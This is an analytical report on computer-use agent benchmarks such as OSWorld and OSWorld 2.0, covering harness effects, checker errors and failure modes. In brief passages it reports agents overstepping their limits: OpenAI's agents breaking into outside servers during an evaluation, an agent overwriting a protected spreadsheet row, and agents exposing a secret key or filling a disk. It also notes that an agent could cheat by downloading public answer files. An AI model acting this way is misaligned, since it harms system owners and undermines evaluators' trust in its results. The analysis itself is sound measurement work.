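Longer runs also improve scores only up to a point. UI-TARS-2's OSWorld score kept rising as ByteDance allowed it more steps, even though reinforcement learning had trained it to finish some tasks in fewer. But on the much longer tasks of *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13% completion, while Claude Opus 4.8 reached 20.6% by using more than five times as many tokens.

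An agent can also use extra computation to look ahead. A world model tries to predict the screen an action would produce, without performing the action. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) includes a test set-up that saves the virtual machine, tries each candidate action and records the resulting screen. The paper found that a world model's predictions brought little benefit to agents that already had tutorials.

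### Changing the harness around a current model

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness meant to stop agents from losing track of long tasks. It divides the work among three copies of a model. A manager keeps a record of the remaining work and assigns one piece at a time. An executor does the work with a fresh memory, and an auditor inspects the result but cannot change it. The manager marks a piece as finished only when the auditor's evidence supports it.

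In one example, an ordinary agent noticed that a dialog box in the network program Wireshark wasn't responding, but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. The new harness recorded the failed attempt and the missing evidence, and later executors collected that evidence. The score on the task rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

On WeaveBench, which has 114 tasks combining GUI and command-line work, Qwen 3.7-Plus completed 51.8% of tasks with Claude Code alone and 80.7% with the new harness around it. The model, tools and machine permissions were the same. But the new harness used 2.3 times as many tokens, so some of the 28.9-point gain may come from extra computation rather than better organisation.

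The harness also raised Qwen's completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 from 2.8% to 8.3%, while output tokens rose from 28,900 to 104,000 per task. This is a weaker comparison because the new set-up could also use the command line. With Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller test on 34 tasks gave a rise from 20.6% to 35.3%, which works out as 12 completed tasks instead of seven. (The paper's abstract gives 20.0% and 34.3%, which would fit the same numbers of completed tasks out of 35.)

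Better organisation doesn't always require more tokens. On WeaveBench's 17 game tasks, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score from 0.680 to 0.809 while using about a third fewer tokens. With the harness, Qwen 3.7-Plus rose from 0.524 to 0.733, which beat Opus's score without it, but Qwen needed about twice as many tokens as Opus.

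## Audits of what the scores measure

Claude Opus 4.7's score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 78.0% to 82.8% when Anthropic retested the same model with a revised harness. Researchers who have audited the benchmarks have found several other ways that scores can overstate an agent's improvement, and some ways that they can understate it. Most of the evidence concerns desktop tasks because researchers have examined OSWorld most closely.

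### How much of OSWorld needs a screen

Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld after its July 2025 repairs, when the best scores were almost 70%. One of its two reviewers sorted all 361 tasks by whether an agent could do them with typed commands and whether they contained serious errors. The other gave a second opinion on a random sample, and the published percentages take into account how often the two agreed.

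About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, the window in which a user types commands. One asks the agent to force-quit a frozen word processor "from the command line". Another 30% were meant to be done through the GUI, but a script can replace much of the clicking. One such task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. The agent has to look at the screen to find out which spreadsheet is open, but a few lines of Python can do the rest.

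Epoch AI saw some agents download Python packages for editing spreadsheets even when their harness included no tool for running code, though it didn't count how often this happened. Higher scores on nearly half of OSWorld's tasks may therefore come from better programming. In the OS-Helix experiments, letting the trained model run code raised its score by about ten points.

Someone who just wants the cells filled in won't mind. The difference matters for programs that offer no practical alternative to the mouse.

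The tasks are also short. Abhyankar and colleagues worked out the fewest clicks, keystrokes and text entries each one requires, and Epoch AI reports a median of six. Only about 12% of tasks require more than 20 actions, and 5% require more than 50.

### An ambiguous request and a lax check

In one OSWorld task, the agent must align the first textbox on each of three slides to the right, center and left, respectively. "Align" could mean moving the text inside the box or moving the box itself. On two of the slides, several boxes form a single group, so "the first textbox" could mean the top box or the whole group.

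One of Epoch AI's authors thought the request too ambiguous to score. The other guessed that the agent should align only the text in the top box of each group, which is what the checker tests for. An agent that skilfully moved the boxes instead would fail. Both authors noticed that such requests seemed less ambiguous the better they knew the conventions for slides or code. A model that has learned more of these conventions could therefore score higher here without getting any better at using the software.

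Epoch AI reasons that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, because the students in the original study completed 72%. The true share could be higher, because a student who guessed correctly on an ambiguous task was counted as successful.

Another task has the opposite fault. A spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom, and the user complains that the cells are too big to click and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The checker only confirms that the zoom level has fallen, so an agent that clicks carelessly on the zoom bar and shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% gets full marks.

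Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of tasks have serious errors, which it considers normal for an AI benchmark. Some checkers are too strict. One task asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checker requires pickup and return at noon, a time not given in the request. In another, the agent must calculate a price from a table, and the stored answer is 24.93, while the reviewers got 25.27. The effects of strict and lax checks partly cancel out, so a 10% error rate doesn't mean that scores are off by ten points.

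### What the OSWorld team repaired

XLANG Lab, which made the benchmark, had described many of these problems before the review. It says it spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before the 2024 release, and users still reported about 300 issues.

Many of the faults came from live websites. An internet speed-test site removed the export button that one task depended on, and a car-rental site began showing CAPTCHAs. The team replaced one heavily protected ticket site with a similar one, extended booking periods from four months to more than eight, and flagged the tasks most likely to break again.

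Some tasks went wrong before the agent did anything. In one, the agent had to paste a screenshot at the cursor, which a setup script was meant to move to the ninth line by pressing the down arrow eight times. If the word processor was still loading, the key presses had no effect and the cursor stayed in the wrong place.

In other cases, the team had missed a valid solution. It had classed a request to change the background in VS Code as impossible, so the correct answer was FAIL, but an agent could do it by installing an extension. The old checker for e-books multiplied the accuracy of separate parts, and the new one averages them. If four parts each matched 90%, the old score would be about 66% ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$) and the new score would be 90%.

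Most of these repairs let correct work pass, but a few made tasks stricter, for example by telling the agent to use only a program's built-in features. OpenAI's agents scored nearly the same on the two versions, so the net effect on scores may have been small.

Epoch AI found that the team kept making changes after July, editing about 10% of the instructions. Epoch AI calls this highly unusual for a benchmark of this kind and bad for comparisons over time. XLANG Lab had already argued against leaving the tasks unchanged because the published scores were becoming less comparable anyway. Groups that tested agents on their own computers were keeping their fixes private, and some were changing tasks to get higher scores.

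Both have a point, and numbered versions would have met most of Epoch AI's objection. Instead, many people call every version "OSWorld". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 did so too until 6 February, the day after the model's release, when the company changed every mention to "OSWorld-Verified".

### The same model in another harness

LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the original score of 78.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. The software company Vellum, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, says the score became 82.8% after Anthropic fixed a bug in the zoom tool and let the model produce more tokens. gentic.news reports that the token limit rose from 16,000 to 128,000 per turn. Anthropic announced one new score for both changes, so outsiders can't tell which raised the score more.

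Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% with the revised harness. That is 5.4 points above the 78.0% Opus 4.7 scored with the old harness, but only 0.6 points, or about two tasks, above Opus 4.7's score with the revised one. Claude Mythos Preview gained 5.8 points from Anthropic's revision without any change to the model. The new scores aren't inflated, and the old 78.0% probably understated what Opus 4.7 could do. But the difference between an old score and a new one can't all be credited to the model.

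On Macs, the harness mattered far more. Fu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *MacAgentBench*, tested 16 models on 676 tasks in 25 applications, with at most 50 steps per task. They used three harnesses:

- The simplest gave the model screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard.
- Agent S3 divided the work among several agents.
- OpenClaw ran on the Mac itself, with access to the command line, Apple's scripting language and a library of ready-made recipes for particular jobs, called skills.

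The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in a single attempt. The recipe columns leave out tasks where it was unclear whether one of OpenClaw's recipes applied.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.6, all tasks | Recipe exists | No recipe | GPT-5.4, all tasks | Recipe exists | No recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots, mouse and keyboard | 39.2 | 55.9 | 16.2 | 58.4 | 67.6 | 45.6 |
| Agent S3 | 66.9 | 84.3 | 48.8 | 58.9 | 72.6 | 41.9 |
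| OpenClaw | 73.7 | 89.4 | 45.6 | 60.7 | 77.9 | 33.8 |

GPT-5.4 beat Claude by 19 points with the simplest harness but lost by 13 with OpenClaw, so a ranking of the two models means little unless it specifies the harness.

Fu and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw leads mainly because of the recipes. That fits its lead over Agent S3, which disappears on tasks without a recipe. But the recipes don't explain why Claude did so much better with OpenClaw than with the mouse alone, since it gained 33.5 points on tasks with a recipe and 29.4 on tasks without one. The command line and scripting probably account for much of that gain. The recipes look more important for GPT-5.4, since OpenClaw raised its score by about ten points on tasks with a recipe and lowered it by about 12 on the others.

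The tasks with recipes were also easier to begin with. Claude did far better on them even in the simplest harness, which had no recipes.

An agent can score higher than 39.2% on a Mac with a mouse. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 69.2% on the same benchmark for an agent that used only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, although its developers ran it on physical Mac minis instead of virtual machines. Claude may have been a poor match for the plain harness.

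Companies sometimes change the benchmark itself as well as the harness. Steel.dev lists an Anthropic result of 77.9% on OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks than the original OSWorld, and warns that the run used modified tasks and grading.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

OSWorld's headline scores mostly come from one attempt per task, so they don't show whether an agent would succeed again. In the Mac tests, Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw solved 85.2% of tasks in at least one of four attempts and 58.6% in all four.

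The four attempts were probably not exact repeats. Fu and colleagues started from 169 tasks, some adapted from an older Mac benchmark and the rest new, and made four variants of each by changing the wording and details such as file names and dates. All their four-attempt percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 169, which suggests that they counted one attempt at each variant. If so, Claude solved all four variants of 99 tasks, some but not all variants of 45, and none of the variants of 25.

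As with OS-Helix, the agent tended to succeed or fail on the same tasks each time. If four attempts were independent and each had a 73.7% chance of success, all four would succeed on only about 30% of tasks. The 45 tasks with mixed results are the most awkward for a user, because a first success on one of them doesn't reliably predict the next result.

With OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 solved 82.8% of tasks at least once, almost as many as Claude, but it solved only 38.5% in all four attempts, 20 points fewer than Claude. OSWorld has no comparable series of past results, so we can't tell from its history whether consistency has improved as fast as single-attempt scores.

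### Correct work that the checkers reject

Dong and colleagues took 150 failed runs from the public records of five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong. Two AI judges from different companies independently reviewed each run, including its screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the AI judges had disagreed.

On OSWorld, ten of 57 failure verdicts (17.5%) were wrong. In eight cases, the agent had completed the task in a way the checker didn't recognise. The other two tasks were broken, including one that asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery information. With so few runs, the true rate of wrong failure verdicts could plausibly be between about 10% and 29%.

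The audit found that five of 23 failures on WebArena were correct answers that the checkers had rejected. AssistantBench, which uses the live web, had five broken tasks out of 23. The audit found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, which tests agents on business software.

The four sets of human reviewers disagreed about how many verdicts were wrong, with estimates ranging from 7.7% to 20.2% of the runs they reviewed. These runs were deliberately chosen to be difficult, so the disagreement would probably be smaller on ordinary runs. Without screenshots, the AI judges caught only a little more than half as many checker mistakes, so such mistakes may go unnoticed in published records without images.

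The effect on the trend is easy to work out in a simplified case. If an agent does a share $a$ of tasks correctly, and the checker rejects all correct work on a share $e$ of tasks, the recorded score is

$$s = a(1-e)$$

If $e$ is 10%, an agent that improved from 20% to 95% would appear to go from 18% to 85.5%. The measured gain would be 67.5 points instead of 75, and any other gain would also be understated by a tenth. On OSWorld-Verified, $e$ is unlikely to be much above 10%, because one framework has scored 90.2%.

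*Qwen-CUA* reports that the official checker for the Mac tests never gives credit for 12 tasks involving the clock. These belong to a group of 44 system tasks on which the agent scored 72.7%, or 32 out of 44, so it apparently passed every task in the group that the checker could credit.

Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit can't show how often checkers accept bad work. Epoch AI points out that OSWorld's answer files are public and its virtual machines are online, so an agent could cheat by downloading part of the answer, although Epoch AI knew of no case. *OSWorld-Pro* argues for examining how agents reach a result, citing the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside servers during an evaluation.

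### High scores that don't carry over

A model can also do well on OSWorld because its training covered similar tasks. *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark with a broader range of software, gives some reason to suspect this. GUI-OWL-1.5-8B had a reported score of 52.3% on OSWorld-Verified but completed 5.7% of the tasks on OpenComputer. EvoCUA-8B scored 46.1% on OSWorld-Verified and 10.9% on OpenComputer. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5.4, which scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified and 68.3% on OpenComputer.

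Both models whose scores collapsed are small, and small models' scores may just drop more when tasks get slightly harder. That is less likely to explain the result for MiniMax M3. It scored 75.2% on OSWorld, about eight points behind Claude Opus 4.8, but completed 28.9% of tasks on *OSWorld-Pro*, 49 points behind. The best open model on *OSWorld-Pro* completed 55.1%, although open models have passed 80% on OSWorld. Open models may therefore lag the leading models by considerably more than the few months their OSWorld scores suggest.

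OSWorld-Pro's tasks use an average of 3.45 programs, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and include unfamiliar programs and versions of Linux. Each task has an average of 9.2 subgoals, which depend on earlier ones. Claude Opus 5 met every feasible subgoal on 75.7% of tasks, which is its reported score, and met 85.6% of the feasible subgoals. It scored 83.4% on OSWorld, but OSWorld-Pro's tasks are new and longer, so the gap doesn't mean that OSWorld overstated its ability by eight points.

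Counting subgoals met instead of tasks finished can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol met 93.1% of feasible subgoals, well ahead of Claude Opus 5, but finished 74.8% of tasks, slightly fewer than Opus 5.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge in these tests. The developers first had people spend more than 5,000 hours labeling the steps of recorded runs, then compared the model's verdicts with those labels. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for a second human reviewer. Agreement was high, but one misjudged subgoal can change the verdict on a whole task, so differences of one or two points between models mean little.

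### Wasted steps and delay

Claude Opus 5 finished one OSWorld-Pro task after getting stuck several times, once for 59 steps of irrelevant actions. Records of each step also show improvement that the completion rates miss, as in these results for three versions of Claude Opus from *OSWorld-Pro*:

| Model | Tasks completed | Steps per task | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps per impossible subgoal | Drags and pointer moves that made progress |
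|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 98.8 | 8.7 | 32.2 | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 67.1 | 6.7 | 12.1 | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 76.0 | 7.2 | 9.5 | 73.9% |

Completion hardly changed, but the newest model gave up on impossible subgoals after less than a third as many steps as Opus 4.7, and both later models were much better at dragging. Models may have made similar gains that don't show up in the flat OSWorld scores of mid-2026.

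An agent that takes fewer steps is not always faster. Kimi K3 used only 42.2 steps per task but generated about 126,000 tokens, more than five times as many as Claude Opus 5, because its reasoning was long and it packed several actions into each step. Price can vary even more. GPT-5.6 Luna completed almost the same share of tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol but cost $0.51 per task, compared with $9.56 for Sol.

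Dong and colleagues found that repeating an action that does nothing was the decisive mistake in 29.5% of genuine failures. One agent clicked a button labelled "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results".

Slowness can itself cause a failure when a button or link is available only briefly. Dong and colleagues propose a measure of how much room an agent had to spare. If the target stays usable for $R$ chances to act, and the agent acts correctly on chance $r$, then

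$$S_{\text{win}} = \frac{R-r+1}{R}$$

An agent that clicks on the fourth of ten chances scores 0.7, and one that misses the window scores 0. OSWorld's success rate does not penalize delay, so an agent that takes 20 minutes can score the same as one that takes two.

### How much of the rise could be an artefact

The faults push OSWorld's recorded progress in different directions, and some matter only for certain questions.

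| Fault | Effect on the recorded rise | Evidence of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Better harnesses | Inflates it | 4.8 and 5.8 points for two unchanged Claude models |
| Larger step budgets | Inflate it | 20 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 15 and 100 steps |
| More forgiving checkers | Inflate it | No visible gain in one rough comparison |
| Scripts in place of clicks | Inflate gains in screen use, but not in finished work | About ten points for OS-Helix-27B |
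| Training on similar tasks | Inflates it, mainly for some open models | Large drops on newer benchmarks |
| Checkers that reject correct work | Hide it | Probably no more than about 10% of tasks |
| Websites that change | Hide it until someone repairs the task | About 10% of tasks rely on live data |
| No record of speed or wasted steps | Hides it | Large gains between Claude Opus versions with equal completion |
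| Differences between single runs | Add noise | Often a few points |
| Lax checks | Unclear, since they help weak agents too | Unknown |

Between April 2024 and May 2026, the best single-model score rose by 71 points, from 12.24% to 83.4%. A harsh estimate would subtract six points for the revised harness, 20 for the larger step budget and ten for the repaired checkers. The last figure is a guess, and a high one, since OpenAI's scores differed little between versions. About 35 points would remain, or half of the recorded rise.

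That estimate is almost certainly too harsh. The deductions overlap, because a higher token limit and a larger step budget both let the model do more work on each task. Using 100 steps well is also a real improvement, since some older models did no better with more than 50. Without the deduction for steps, the possible artefact is 16 points, less than a quarter of the rise, and checkers that reject correct work offset part of that by lowering scores.

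It is less clear how much agents have improved at using the screen itself. They can do about 45% of OSWorld's tasks with little or no clicking, and the overall scores don't show how much of the rise came from the other 55%.

Some comparisons avoid most of these problems by giving two models the same tasks in the same harness. On *OSWorld-Pro*, Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters completed 10.2% of tasks, and Qwen 3.8 of the same size completed 32.1%. Repaired tasks and changes to the harness can't explain that gain. The newer model may have had more training on similar tasks, but *OSWorld-Pro* also includes programs and versions of Linux that OSWorld doesn't.

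## Tasks that take people an hour or more

The median OSWorld task took students under two minutes, so an agent could pass most of the benchmark without keeping track of much. OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab released on 26 June 2026, has tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In the first results, the best agent finished 20.6% of them. By early September companies were reporting scores above 70%, but most of that increase came from counting checkpoints instead of finished tasks. The share of tasks finished also rose quickly. Claude Opus 5, released four weeks after the benchmark, finished either 31% or 44%, depending on which of two published entries is right.

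### How OSWorld 2.0 works

The benchmark has 108 tasks, and about 70% of them take a person more than an hour. Live websites had broken many of the original OSWorld tasks, so XLANG Lab built or hosted 31 websites for the new ones, including imitations of Gmail, Slack and an online bank. Most of the sites have invented names, such as MailHub for the email site, so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't open the real Gmail by mistake. The tasks also require specialist desktop programs, such as FreeCAD for mechanical design and Shotcut for video editing.

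A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks, according to *OSWORLD 2.0*. The annotators learned unfamiliar software from tutorials and manuals, and took ideas from online discussions and their own work. Interviews with practitioners supplied only a few tasks because they were expensive. The tasks therefore reflect how informed outsiders understand professional work.

The human times are rough because XLANG Lab based each one on ranges from two annotators, taking the geometric mean of the two midpoints. If one annotator chose 30 to 60 minutes and the other chose one to three hours, the task would count as about 73 minutes ($\sqrt{45 \times 120} \approx 73$). XLANG Lab's main results include no human success rate to compare with the agents' rates.

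In ten of the tasks, new emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working and change what it should do. In six, some information is missing or inconsistent, and the agent has to ask a simulated user, a language model given a fixed set of facts.

A checker compares the final state with an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. Programs determine most of the score, and language models determine 11.53%, usually where the result is an image or a piece of writing. In a trial, the verdicts of XLANG Lab's chosen judge model matched those of human reviewers on 98.5% of the checkpoints.

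### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, the agent has to claim expenses for a trip to the NeurIPS conference and a talk at Stanford. The expense policy is already open in a word processor, the receipts are in the email account, and the charges are in the bank account. The agent also has to get the user's personal details from an earlier claim.

In the run that XLANG Lab describes, the agent first scrolled through the policy to find the account codes, which are 10120 for conference airfare and a different code for living costs. It then went through the inbox. One Airbnb receipt lists four nights at $461.50 each, a service fee of $260.61, taxes of $247.38 and a total of $2,353.99, and only the total belongs in the claim.

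At step 139 the agent opened the earlier claim and found the employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else. At step 249 it filtered the bank transactions by travel and found the four matching charges. It wrote a short Python program to build three attachments, filled in five expense lines, chose an approver and submitted the claim at step 492.

The claim scored 0.76 because the agent entered the wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. An agent from 2025 could have done nearly every individual step. The hard part was keeping track of exact details from the policy and receipts over hundreds of steps and entering them in the right boxes. Binary completion gives the run no credit for the parts it got right, which is probably fair because the accounts department might well send the claim back to the user.

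### The first results

XLANG Lab gave each model up to 500 steps and its highest available reasoning setting, except that Qwen 3.7-Plus ran with reasoning off. In the "batched" runs, a model could issue several actions before seeing the next screenshot. The last column is the average cost divided by the completion rate, which spreads the cost of failed attempts over the completed tasks.

| Model | Actions | Tasks finished | Partial score | Cost per task | Cost per finished task |
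|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Single | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76.10 | $411 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | $185 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Single | 13.9% | 49.1% | $35.80 | $258 |
| GPT-5.5 | Batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | $269 |
| MiniMax M3 | Single | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | $52 |
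| Kimi 2.6 | Single | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 | $143 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | Single | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 | $136 |

MiniMax M3 cost the least per finished task, but it finished only five of the 108 tasks. The last column also leaves out the work of checking which tasks were finished. With MiniMax M3, someone would have to check all 108 results to find those five.

The strongest models had similar partial scores and differed mainly in how often they finished tasks. GPT-5.5 and the batched Claude Opus 4.7 had checkpoint scores less than a point apart, but Claude finished 18.2% of tasks and GPT-5.5 finished 13.0%.

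A larger step budget helped some models much more than others. Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the project, lists results for budgets of 150, 300 and 500 steps on its *OSWORLD 2.0* page. GPT-5.5 finished 13% of tasks at all three budgets. Claude Opus 4.7, taking one action at a time, finished 4.6%, 13% and 13.9%, respectively.

Completion fell with the length of the task, though not smoothly. XLANG Lab published this breakdown for four models, not including Claude Opus 4.8:

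| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row come from only 17 tasks. A model that could finish 10% of such tasks would have about a one in six chance of finishing none of the 17 ($0.9^{17} \approx 0.17$). The top row is more surprising, since no model finished a quarter of even the shortest tasks.

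### How the agents failed

XLANG Lab found that the agents could mostly carry out individual actions but lost track of the whole job. In one task, the agent records purchase orders while a manager posts budget rules in a chat channel. Later messages make an exception for one item, raise the hardware limit and change the approved supplier. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval that arrived late.

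Other failures came from how agents see the screen. A hotel-booking site shows a pop-up that drifts across the screen, which people can close easily. The agent takes a screenshot, locates the close button, and clicks, but by then the button has moved. In FreeCAD, an agent spent 202 steps rebuilding a bracket from an engineering drawing. The result looked right, but the main cylinder had the wrong diameter, and the run scored 0.35.

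For a broader count, GPT-5.5 labelled the problems in each run using a written report of the run, and people checked the labels. A run can have several labels, and a label doesn't necessarily mean the problem caused the failure.

| Problem | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible result with a required detail wrong | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Stopped with important work undone or unchecked | 83.3% | 79.6% |
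| Repeated retries without getting anywhere | 56.5% | 90.7% |
| Misread or missed something on the screen | 20.4% | 46.3% |
| Ran short of steps or time | 0.9% | 24.1% |
| Possible mismatch between the work and the recorded state | 42.6% | 39.8% |

GPT-5.5 probably had fewer problems with the screen because it used the screen less. It did more than 70% of the tasks mainly through code, files or programming interfaces, while Claude Opus 4.7 tended to combine code with clicking.

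The most common problems suggest that agents would do much better if they checked their work. Every model spent less than 7% of its activity recovering from errors and repairing them. But flaws in the benchmark may have caused some of the failures. In a visa task, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that a bank certificate showed $12,000 when the programme cost $18,000. It asked the user for a new certificate, checked it and submitted the application, but lost credit because the checker mishandled the format of a correct answer. The last row of the table marks only possible mismatches, so it can't be used to calculate a corrected score, but the true completion rates could be several points higher.

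Agents can also cause damage that the completion score doesn't measure, even when they finish the task. One agent uploaded a software project successfully but exposed a secret access key stored in one of the project's files. Another downloaded 372 MB of audio despite finding that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left. XLANG Lab reports such side effects separately.

### Scores after June

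A model's published score depends on how the source measures it. Epoch AI charts the share of tasks finished, which is 20.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives only partial-credit scores and lists the same model at 54.8%.

The benchmark has also changed. XLANG Lab gives each release a dated version number and says results are comparable only within one release. The June results used v2026.06.24. In September, OpenAI used v2026.08.08 for GPT-6 Astra and ran only the offline tasks, which work without an internet connection.

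| Model | Tasks finished | Partial score | Task set and release | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Full set, v2026.06.24 | XLANG Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Not stated | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% | Not stated | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% | Not stated | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Not stated | Snorkel AI |
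| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 26.9% | 62.0% | Not stated | Snorkel AI |
| Sai, from the company Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% | Not stated | Steel.dev |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Modified tasks and grading, v2026.08.08 | Steel.dev, from Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | — | 65.7% | Offline tasks, v2026.08.08 | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | — | 70.2% | Offline tasks, v2026.08.08 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | — | 72.6% | Offline tasks, v2026.08.08 | OpenAI |

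The partial score rose from 54.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra in ten weeks, a gain of about 18 points. Comparing 20.6% with 73% misleadingly gives a gain of 52 points, because the first figure is the share of tasks Claude Opus 4.8 finished and the second is the share of checkpoints GPT-6 Astra met. The offline tasks may account for some of the 18 points, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored three points higher on them than in Snorkel AI's list.

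OpenAI gave a partial score for Astra but no completion rate. That rate could fall within a wide range, because agents that meet more checkpoints don't always finish more tasks. Sai met 73.0% of checkpoints and finished 28.3% of tasks, while Muse Spark 1.3 met fewer checkpoints but finished 39.3%. OpenAI had also omitted the completion rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, for which Steel.dev's *OSWORLD 2.0* page listed only a self-reported partial score of 62.6%.

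Anthropic reports a score of 81.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. This would be the highest in either column, but the table omits it because its metric, task set and release are unclear.

The best evidence of progress in completing whole tasks comes from Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July. Snorkel AI lists the model twice at each effort level, with different completion rates each time. At maximum effort the two rates are 13 points apart, and Snorkel AI doesn't explain the difference. The higher rate, 44.33%, matches 43 tasks out of 97 but no whole number out of the full 108, so some tasks were probably missing from that run. Counting 11 missing tasks as failures would lower the rate to 39.8%.

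Even the lower entry, 31.4%, is 11 points above Claude Opus 4.8's score. With about 100 tasks, a score of this size has a margin of error of eight or nine points in each direction, so the lower entry alone would be only moderate evidence of improvement, while the higher one is strong evidence.

The two metrics together also show how far the models got on unfinished tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 20.6 points of its partial score from tasks it finished and the other 34.2 points from the 79.4% it didn't finish, so it averaged 43% on the unfinished tasks. The same calculation gives 60% for the higher Opus 5 entry, which also finished more tasks.

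Small and cheap models also improved quickly. Yutori lists partial scores of 33.8%, 50.6% and 59.0% for three successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, scored 50.2%, slightly above GPT-5.5's result in June. Yutori's own agent, Navigator n2, scored 65.2%. These are mostly the companies' own figures.

MiniMax M3 finished five tasks (4.6%) in June, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash later finished 29 (26.9%). Only the newer model could batch its actions, but batching added just two points for Claude Opus 4.8 and about four for Opus 4.7, so most of the gain probably had other causes.

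### Time per task

OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also scored seven points higher. The times come from what OpenAI calls latency simulations, not from timings on customers' computers.

Astra's time of forty minutes is shorter than the human median of 1.6 hours, but the two times cover different work. The human times are for finished work on the full set of tasks, while Astra's time is for the offline tasks and includes runs in which it met only some of the checkpoints. An agent that stops too early will look fast on this measure.

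### Does one error rate explain both benchmarks?

Agents may fail more often at long tasks only because more steps give them more chances to make a mistake. In the simplest model of this, an agent gets each step right with the same probability $p$ and never recovers from a mistake, so it finishes a task of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$.

According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, where tasks take agents about 30 steps. (R&D World (2026) gives 83.4%, citing Anthropic, and the difference doesn't matter here.) Solving $p^{30} = 0.835$ gives $p \approx 0.994$, or 99.4% per step. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 190 steps on OSWorld 2.0 when it took one action at a time, so the model predicts that it would finish

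$$0.835^{190/30} \approx 0.32$$

or 32% of the tasks. It finished 18.5%.

The same calculation is much more accurate for Claude Opus 4.7, which gentic.news lists at 82.8% on OSWorld-Verified and which averaged 318 steps on OSWorld 2.0. The calculation predicts that the model would finish 13.5% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, and it finished 13.9%.

Neither result is strong evidence, because small changes to the inputs change the predictions a lot. The 82.8% score comes from Anthropic's revised harness, which has a higher token limit. XLANG Lab capped output at 16,000 tokens on OSWorld 2.0, as the old harness did, so the older score of 78.0% may be the better match. Using 78.0% changes the prediction to 7%, which removes the close agreement.

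The gap between the predicted and observed scores for Claude Opus 4.8 is just as sensitive to assumptions. The prediction assumes 30 steps per OSWorld task, which is typical for agents but was not measured for this model. If Opus 4.8 needed only 20, the prediction would be 18%, almost exactly the observed score.

Steps also vary in size. In the batched runs, Claude Opus 4.8 took an average of 103 steps containing 482 tool calls, and it finished 20.6% of tasks. Applying the 99.4% rate to each step predicts 54%, and applying it to each tool call predicts 6%.

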